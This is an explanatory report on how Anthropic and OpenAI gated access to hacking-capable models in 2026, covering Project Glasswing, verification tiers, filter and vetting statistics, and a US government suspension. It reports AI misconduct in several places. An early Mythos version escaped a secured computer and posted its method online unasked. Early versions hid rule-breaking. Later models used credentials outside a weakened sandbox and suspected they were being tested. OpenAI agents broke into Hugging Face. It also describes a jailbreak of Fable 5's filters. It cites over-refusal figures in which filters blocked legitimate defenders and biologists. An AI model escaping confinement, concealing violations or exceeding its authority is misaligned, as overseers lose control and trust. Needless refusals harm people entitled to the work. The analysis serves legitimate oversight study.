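At launch, over 99 per cent of the flaws still needed repair by software makers, and Anthropic could not describe those without helping attackers. For some of them it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. After the repair, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the company had that exact text in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, readers cannot use the hash to check what the document contains.

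### Who could use it, and on what terms

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's own staff | A 24-hour review came first |
| 7 April | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations, some of which had used the model for weeks | Cybersecurity work only |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
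| About a week later | The public, through a related model, Claude Fable 5 | More restrictions than the partners' new version, Mythos 5 |

The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It promised to report results within 90 days and published the first ones after 45 days.

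Automated monitors sorted hacking requests to Mythos Preview into three groups: almost always harmful, such as writing a computer worm; sometimes legitimate but potentially very harmful, such as building exploits; and mostly legitimate, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic blocked none of them for its partners, because defenders sometimes need to do all of these things, so protection against misuse depended mainly on who was given access. Anthropic planned to block the first group and most of the second in future public models.

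### What the system card disclosed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was the company's first for a model that it was not offering for general sale. It has more than 240 pages and describes several embarrassing incidents. In one test, a researcher had a simulated user tell an early version to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic wrote that it had seen no clear case of such concealment in the final version.

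In a footnote in the card, Anthropic wrote that withholding the model "does not stem from" its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, the company had assessed the risks from known biological and chemical weapons, new weapons of these kinds, harmful actions by the model itself, and automated research, and judged all of them low or not applicable. The assessment did not cover hacking by users, which was the main reason for keeping the model from the public.

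So the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The company used its own judgement, as OpenAI had with GPT-2. That judgement may have been sound, but outsiders had no published criterion for when the restriction should begin or end.

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* accuses the company of breaking a rule in its own policy. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an account of how the model changes its earlier risk assessment. The paper argues that this account came too late, because partners had access before 7 April. The charge depends on whether that early access counts as a release under the policy. A company that relies on gated access should decide in advance whether such access counts as a release, since a model can do harm even when only partners can use it.

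### What independent tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

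In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation of an attack, this one on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part that involved ordinary computers. It had since completed that simulation too, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. As in AISI's later tests of open-weight models, neither simulation had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

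The size of the improvement over Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the skill in question.

| Test | Who ran it | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description | Anthropic | 83% | 67% |
| Average progress in the company-network attack | AISI | 22 of 32 steps | 16 of 32 steps |
| Exploits for 898 known flaws (ExploitGym) | Anthropic, on a test by university researchers | 157 | 15 |
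| Full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine through 41 known flaws (ExploitBench) | Anthropic, with results that the test's designers verified | 21 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was moderately better at reproducing flaws and far better at turning them into attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the ability to develop attacks one of Anthropic's primary reasons for restricting the model. But within three weeks of the launch, AISI had found another developer's model slightly ahead on expert-level tasks.

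Outsiders could check a few of the findings too. The software developer Simon Willison looked up the OpenBSD flaw in that project's public records and found a repair dated 25 March, in code that was indeed about 27 years old (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). He also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl, two widely used open-source projects, who said that AI-written bug reports had recently gone from mostly rubbish to mostly good. They were describing AI tools in general, so their remarks support the warning about hacking but also suggest that Mythos Preview was not the only cause for concern.

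### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells AI security tools, gave small, mostly open-weight models the code containing the best-known flaws Anthropic had discovered. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one model identified the whole chain of errors.

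Fort picked out the relevant function for the small models and explained its role, while Mythos Preview searched entire projects. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Fort's test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort replied, in effect, that ordinary software can do much of the work of narrowing the search. Anthropic's set-up ranked files by how likely they were to contain flaws and assigned each copy of the model one file.

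A later check exposed a bigger weakness. Fort showed six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. Someone would then have to check about 500 false alarms to separate them from the ten real flaws. AISLE has since built a scanner to reduce this problem. Its paper *System Over Model* reports that some small open-weight models did surprisingly well at recognising both flawed and repaired code.

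The small models could also discuss how to attack FreeBSD, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to fit its attack into the available space. Some proposed other methods, which Fort did not test. His experiment is therefore good evidence that help with finding flaws was already widely available, but weak evidence that the same was true of help with complete attacks.

### Five explanations for the restriction

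Anthropic said defenders needed time to fix software before similar models became common. Sceptics suspected other reasons, each of which would have left different evidence.

| Possible main reason | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders need time | Access for organisations that maintain important software, for defence only, until safeguards are ready | The partners and terms fit, but the timing of the June release is harder to explain |
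| Computing power is scarce | Limits on how much customers use, whatever they use it for | Anthropic limited the purpose and gave away up to $100 million of use |
| Rivals might copy the model | No access for companies that build competing models | Google and Microsoft had access from the start |
| Publicity | Dramatic claims that shrink under testing, soon followed by a product | A product followed in two months, but tests supported the main claims |
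| A higher price | Sale to whoever would pay most | The price was high, but free use came first and wealth alone did not buy entry |

The June release is the hardest fact to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. About a week later it released Fable 5 to all its customers. ForkLog reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying architecture and differ mainly in their restrictions. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, accepted weaker ones, or used crude filters that also blocked legitimate users. Unless the safeguards worked, the release ended the defenders' head start while most of the reported flaws were still unfixed. The US government soon suspended access to both models.

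A shortage of computing power could explain why the first group given access was small. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes a commenter who suspected that the model was extremely expensive to run. Anthropic's staff were also using it heavily, according to the company's risk report, so Anthropic may have preferred to keep capacity for itself. Subscribers were due to start paying extra for Fable 5 on 23 June, which also fits a shortage. But a shortage alone would give Anthropic no reason to limit access to security work. Anthropic also offered $100 million of free usage, which buys 800 billion output tokens at the published price and is a lot to give away during a severe shortage.

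Copying is a commercial threat because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic could forbid this by contract and monitor a few dozen partners more easily than millions of customers. Neither OpenAI nor any Chinese company was among the named partners, and Anthropic wrote that America and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, so fear of copying may have influenced who got access. It probably wasn't the main reason for restricting access, because in June Anthropic began selling answers from a closely related model to anyone.

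The suspicion that Anthropic wanted publicity is better supported. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in the launch, compares it to GPT-2, and points out that Anthropic had little to lose by creating a buzz before a commercial release. OpenAI's Altman called it "fear-based marketing". However, Anthropic could not have kept the model secret by April, because a mistake in its publishing system had already leaked a draft announcement, as described in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The comparison with GPT-2 also fails, because OpenAI had feared a harm it had not measured, whereas Anthropic, as thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos*, was worried about a specific harm that outsiders could test for.

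Price is the weakest explanation for the restriction, because Anthropic could have charged everyone $25 and $125. Free use may still have been meant to win lasting customers, and by October the company was offering several newer models through its programme for security professionals.

Defenders' need for time explains more of the record than any other single reason, but the others may all have contributed. A pharmacist who locks up opioids protects both the public and expensive stock, but whether the lock is sensible depends on the drugs and who might steal them. Similarly, the restriction may have been necessary even if Anthropic profited from it.

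The restriction made good sense for the model's ability to write exploits, but less for its ability to find flaws. Defenders without access mostly needed help finding and repairing flaws, and weaker public models already gave some of that help. Anthropic might have let everyone use the model for those tasks and restricted only exploit writing, since its monitors already distinguished between these uses. This would have been difficult because defenders often build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, so an attacker can make the same request and sound legitimate. Restricting the whole model for a few months was reasonable while Anthropic lacked a filter that could handle such requests.

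### Many flaws found, few repaired

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs services for a large part of the web, found 400 of them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in an earlier version. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired, but it gave much more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

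| Stage, as of 22 May | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went unchecked to maintainers who had asked for them. Maintainers had repaired 14 per cent of those 530. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counts 97 repairs among 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or about 6 per cent. These figures are early, since maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed repairs that nobody announced.

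The larger sample also tempers a claim from April, when Carlini and colleagues reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. In May, only 69 per cent of the real flaws that the model had rated as serious kept that rating. The April sample may have been unusually favourable because Anthropic had filtered the reports before the experts saw them.

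Finding a flaw now took less time than fixing it, because people had to reproduce the flaw, write a report, design a repair and get users to install it. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that controlled their own code made repairs faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Opus 4.7, a public model, to repair over 2,100 flaws. Another commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that some owners cannot make such repairs at all, because hundreds of millions of devices contain software that is difficult to update.

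The value of giving the model only to selected defenders therefore depended more on how many people were available to make repairs than on how good the model was. The first six weeks produced far fewer repairs than a reader might assume from the headline figure of 10,000.

### Outsiders got in on the first day

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's habits exposed in an earlier data theft at another company. The members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They had reportedly not used the model for attacks.

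Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the problem had spread beyond those systems. Nobody appears to have stolen the weights, so Anthropic could shut the group out. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the launch. Anthropic's monitors looked for dangerous requests, so harmless questions from a curious outsider would not necessarily have set them off.

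David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also thought that China must already have access, but gave no evidence. Fortune (2026) drew the more practical lesson that defenders may have less time than the official access list implies. An organisation that postpones repairs because only approved companies have the model is relying on every employee and contractor of those companies not to leak access.

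Although no known harm followed, this was a serious failure because the restricted release relied mainly on vetting for protection. The security requirements for the organisations given access in June were a sensible response to this kind of risk, but they could not protect against a weakness at one of Anthropic's own contractors.

### Who was left out

All eleven named partners were American. The June expansion added organisations in more than 15 countries and brought in power, water, healthcare and communications companies, which the first group had mostly lacked. These operators got access about two months later than the first group, even though Anthropic had mentioned hospitals and power grids in April when explaining why software flaws matter. Some of them benefited indirectly when Microsoft or Cisco fixed products they used, but nobody was searching for flaws in the specialised software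 that only a water company runs.

Maintainers of small open-source projects could apply to Anthropic for access, and the Linux Foundation was a partner, but many maintainers only received reports about flaws that someone else had found. Daniel Stenberg of curl wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that he was spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports. Anthropic donated $4 million and offered $100 million in credits for using the model. Participants could also spend credits on writing repairs, but the credits did not pay volunteers to review those repairs. More money for maintainers would have helped with what Anthropic itself identified as the main bottleneck.

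Lindner expected AI-assisted attacks to hurt small companies most, because they struggle to keep up with more complex threats. These companies were also the least likely to be given access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations to Glasswing. Even 100,000 would be 500 times as many, far more than a company can vet through individual partnerships. On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

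## Access by verified identity: the cyber and biology tiers of OpenAI and Anthropic

Project Glasswing's individual partnerships could reach only a small share of defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes in which security teams and biologists can apply to use a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Applicants get access if they prove their identity and purpose.

### One model at several levels of protection

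A hosted model usually has two layers of safeguards. Training makes the model refuse some requests, and separate filters on the company's servers screen requests and answers. The company can switch off the filters for individual accounts, so one model can serve both vetted and unvetted customers. The trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so the company has to train another version to reduce them.

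Anthropic sells one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which have the same weights but different safeguards. It released both in November 2026, and Fable is available to everyone. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block exploit writing, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and most biology research. An older model answers the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology. Only vetted customers can use Mythos directly, but unvetted customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws.

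### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI announced plans in December 2025 to give known groups special access for security work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. It introduced the system, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the models carried out requests for advanced hacking, such as getting past a login or chaining exploits.

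| Access | Intended work | Model and safeguards | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Ordinary use | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters and trained refusals | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking repairs | GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Exploit development and authorised attacks | GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

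Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol still refused. In one example, a user asked for a tool that would bypass the password store on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without filters, while GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain a method. The test contains only advanced requests, so it is a poor measure of Blue's value for ordinary defence. *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* notes that TechRadar could not independently verify the percentages.

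GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed the worse result to shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a harder exploit test with a standard limit on the number of steps. Many Red customers may therefore benefit more from the lack of refusals than from the extra training.

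Individuals and organisations can apply for both tiers. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires legal declarations about how they will use the model, restricts them to approved uses and monitors what they do. Since September it has also required individual members to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device that prevents an attacker from signing in with a stolen password alone. In its announcement of the tiers, OpenAI does not explain why a member might lose access, who would decide, or whether the member could appeal.

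### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few Red customers. CNA reported that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all approved Red customers the same day and would give them GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks. This is a staged release of a hosted model, so OpenAI can find problems in the first stage that it could not have found from GPT-2's smaller public versions.

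OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for hacking under its safety framework, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. Under OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets.

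OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, 588 of which were previously unknown. OpenAI sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. The repairs should save volunteers some work, though someone still has to check each one.

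It is less clear how many of the flaws still put users at risk. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a CyberScoop report that the software's owners had patched everything, while CNA wrote that Mozilla had begun to release fixes. The Vanguard USA also repeats TechCrunch's report that the search cost $1.2 million. If all of that was spent on Linux, each of the 948 flaws cost about $1,270 to find.

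OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable general model, on most hacking tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. In tests by the security firm Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52 per cent on evading detection, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

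Irregular's last finding seems to conflict with the rating, because the rating's threshold depends on hardened targets. GPT-6 Cyber may be able to do what Astra could not, or OpenAI may count systems as hardened that Irregular would not. OpenAI may also have applied the rating before it was certain, which would be an error on the side of caution. Two of Irregular's three tests can no longer measure how much better a newer model is, because scores on them are already perfect.

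### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level, which covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. The company then merged the program with Glasswing and created three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules in much more detail than OpenAI's announcement.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it permits | What Anthropic asks for | Target for a decision |
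|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development | Proof of past security work, stricter account security, background checks on staff | Two weeks, but currently longer |
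| Specialized | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems and similar targets | The same security, authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government | None |

Some of these checks are stronger than others. Anthropic's software enforces the limits on users by removing an organisation's access in every workspace while it is over its limit. But for background checks, Anthropic accepts the organisation's own declaration. A testing firm can support its application with a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, which a patient attacker could also earn.

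Anthropic prohibits extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline in every tier. In the Red Team tier, its filters still block the deployment of ransomware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Approval for security work does not lift the biology filters. Members need separate approval to use the model on behalf of customers, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly.

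Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The rules provide no appeal for members Anthropic removes.

Anthropic tested the tiers on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, with five attempts at each. It used Opus 5.5 rather than Mythos.

| Access | Attempts that the filters blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
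|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50 of 50, at the first request | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards, about the same as 34 in 50. Anthropic took the results as grounds for confidence that it could share these skills safely. They show that the tiers differ as intended, but also that, for this kind of attack, the filters gave no protection against a Red Team member, so safety in that tier depends on whom Anthropic admits and what it notices afterwards. The test doesn't measure how often the Defense filters block honest work.

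### Biology has a narrower gate

In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Fable's filters passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. By the end of that month Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. The Life Sciences Verification Program was still invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). By November, Anthropic was inviting researchers to apply on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Members can use Mythos for biology with fewer of their requests blocked.

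For biology research, OpenAI gives special access only to select institutions that already have a service agreement with it. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI says it considers biosafety and security controls, among other things, and concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with good purposes. Its terms of trusted access for biology research restrict members to the work in their approved application, such as developing vaccines or analysing genetic data.

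There is good reason to restrict access more tightly in biology than in security, because a software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can send the world's population a repair against a new pathogen. The stricter rules make access hardest for small laboratories and individual researchers, who are the least likely to have a service agreement or a biosafety office.

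### How many attackers get through

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 10 of them are hostile. A check that catches 90 per cent of hostile applicants stops nine and admits one. If it also rejects 5 per cent of the 9,990 legitimate applicants, it turns away about 500 people.

Fewer than 2 per cent of rejected applicants are hostile, so a rejection is weak evidence that an applicant is hostile. This supports letting people reapply, as Anthropic does, but attackers can reapply too. The following figures assume that errors are independent from one review to the next and that everyone who may reapply does.

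| Rule | Attackers admitted, on average | Legitimate users turned away |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 1 | About 500 |
| One review, with a second chance after rejection | 1.9 | About 25 |
| Two reviews, and applicants must pass both | 0.1 | About 975 |

A second chance lets in 475 more honest applicants and roughly one more attacker. That seems reasonable for a tier where the filters still block most attacks, and much less so for one where they block none. Unlimited retries are riskier, because an attacker with a 10 per cent chance on each attempt has a 52 per cent chance of getting in within seven attempts. In practice, the same forged document might fail every time, though an attacker may also learn from each rejection what to forge next.

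Vetting cannot prevent the theft of an honest member's account. Under the simplest rule in the table, the programme has about 9,500 members. If attackers take over one account in a thousand in a year, they gain nine or ten accounts, compared with one by applying. An approved organisation may also have dozens of staff using the model. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April got in with the help of a contractor's employee, not by deceiving a reviewer.

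The companies therefore have to monitor members after admitting them. If attackers controlled ten accounts, and a monitor flagged 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the honest ones each month, it would flag nine hostile accounts and about 95 honest ones. About one in 12 flagged members would be hostile, compared with about one in 57 rejected applicants. Monitoring is more accurate because it examines what people do with the model, which is harder to fake than paperwork. But automatic bans would still remove about ten honest members for every attacker, so people have to read the flagged records before deciding. Monitoring also can't recover an exploit that an attacker has already copied.

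An honest member can also cause harm if the model goes beyond its instructions. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened isolated system, where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files outside the system in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2's outputs included suspicions of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, so it may behave differently in real work. Vetted customers had also spent months using the earlier Mythos models, which were much more prone to going outside the system.

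OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, and said that in its internal tests the model stayed within authorised work more reliably. According to The Vanguard USA, the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems the model may access and to have a separate reviewer approve risky actions.

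### What defenders and scientists lose

Cyber defenders complained throughout 2026 that the best models refused to help with their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates across the leading companies' models, and OpenAI acknowledged that its filters could block legitimate defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio points out that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, refusals kept Hugging Face's staff from using the leading American models to respond. The staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, and OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access.

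Daybreak Blue, which Goller thinks fixes this gap, does so only for organisations that apply before they need access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three. A company that first encountered the filters during such an attack would spend most of it waiting for a decision, and one that Anthropic wrongly rejected would have to wait another week.

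Some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. They are right about exploit writing. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all such requests even in the Blue tier, whereas GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks. OpenAI addresses this with its Red tier, which individuals may also join, but Anthropic lets them apply only for Defense Access, which does not cover exploit development.

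The public models caused a similar dispute. When Fable 5 came out in June, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from researchers who learned that an older model would answer their biology, chemistry and security questions instead. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and might divert some legitimate security work to the older model (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Diversion can also spoil an experiment, because some results may come from Fable and others from Opus. IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record which model gave each answer.

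Anthropic has since relaxed the filters several times:

| Change | Effect, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, August | About 85% fewer diverted biology requests |
| Fable 5.2 compared with Fable 5.1, November | About 55% fewer blocks overall |
| The same, security only | About 60% fewer |
| The same, biology only | About 40% fewer |

The August figure comes from The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* and the others from Help Net Security. Anthropic says the filters in Fable 5.2 are as robust as the earlier ones. If so, most of the blocks it removed had stopped harmless requests, and legitimate users had been refused because the earlier filters were crude rather than because protection required it.

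These figures include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Specialists would have to review a random sample of blocked requests to estimate how many legitimate requests the filters still stop. Averages over all users can also hide much higher rates of intervention in particular groups. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions at launch. If biologists accounted for 50 of 1,000 sessions, and the filters intervened in 40 of those 50 and no others, the overall rate would be 4 per cent but the rate for biologists would be 80 per cent.

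Customers also worry about their data. A penetration tester's requests may describe flaws that a client has not yet repaired, so storing a copy on another company's servers creates a risk. OpenAI told Daybreak customers that they could continue to opt out of having their use train its models, but that does not establish how long it keeps the records for monitoring. Anthropic keeps Mythos requests and answers for 30 days by default, and exempts some customers who already had an agreement that it would store nothing. It plans to let eligible companies hold the records on infrastructure they control while its automated monitoring runs on them. Until that system is available, each exemption protects a client's secrets but leaves Anthropic less to examine if an unauthorized person gains access to the account.

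## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026: when the government controls access

OpenAI and Anthropic choose who joins their own access programmes, but in June 2026 the American government made part of that choice for them. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models already in use and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a third.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary government preview of powerful models |
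| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone |
| 26 June | The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models |
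| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |
| July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally |

### The voluntary preview

The executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review of models with advanced hacking skills. It has three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The tests and the threshold are classified.
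2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Press reports often describe this as a preview of up to 30 days before public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the total delay can be longer because the public usually gets a model only after the partners do. Developers can decline to take part, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

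The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days later, before the agencies had designed the review. Instead of the review, it used export controls, which are compulsory.

### Why Anthropic withdrew both models

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the letter's demand that the company suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". That included Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut out Americans too.

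The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a jailbreak had prompted the directive. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

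### Did the jailbreak add any danger?

The government never explained its reasoning in detail, but it was probably concerned that if one trick could get a little past Fable 5's safeguards, a more patient attacker might get much further. Fable 5 differs only in its safeguards from Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

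Anthropic answered with a test of marginal risk. Three less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic had also set Fable's filters to block any request that did not look clearly safe, including many that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique got only these probably harmless requests past the filters.

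Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he is not a complete outsider, and his word alone doesn't establish what the industry thinks, though the same report mentions a broad group of critics.

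This evidence covers the flaws in Amazon's report, but it does not show what else the technique could have extracted. To find out, a tester would have to try it on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do, such as building the hardest exploits. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and that the government's testers at CAISI agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the public learned of CAISI's verdict from Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the June order.

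Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned a few minor, previously known flaws, and its account of 30 June added the exploit code. The code seems to have been unremarkable, but without it the first statement made the finding sound milder than it was.

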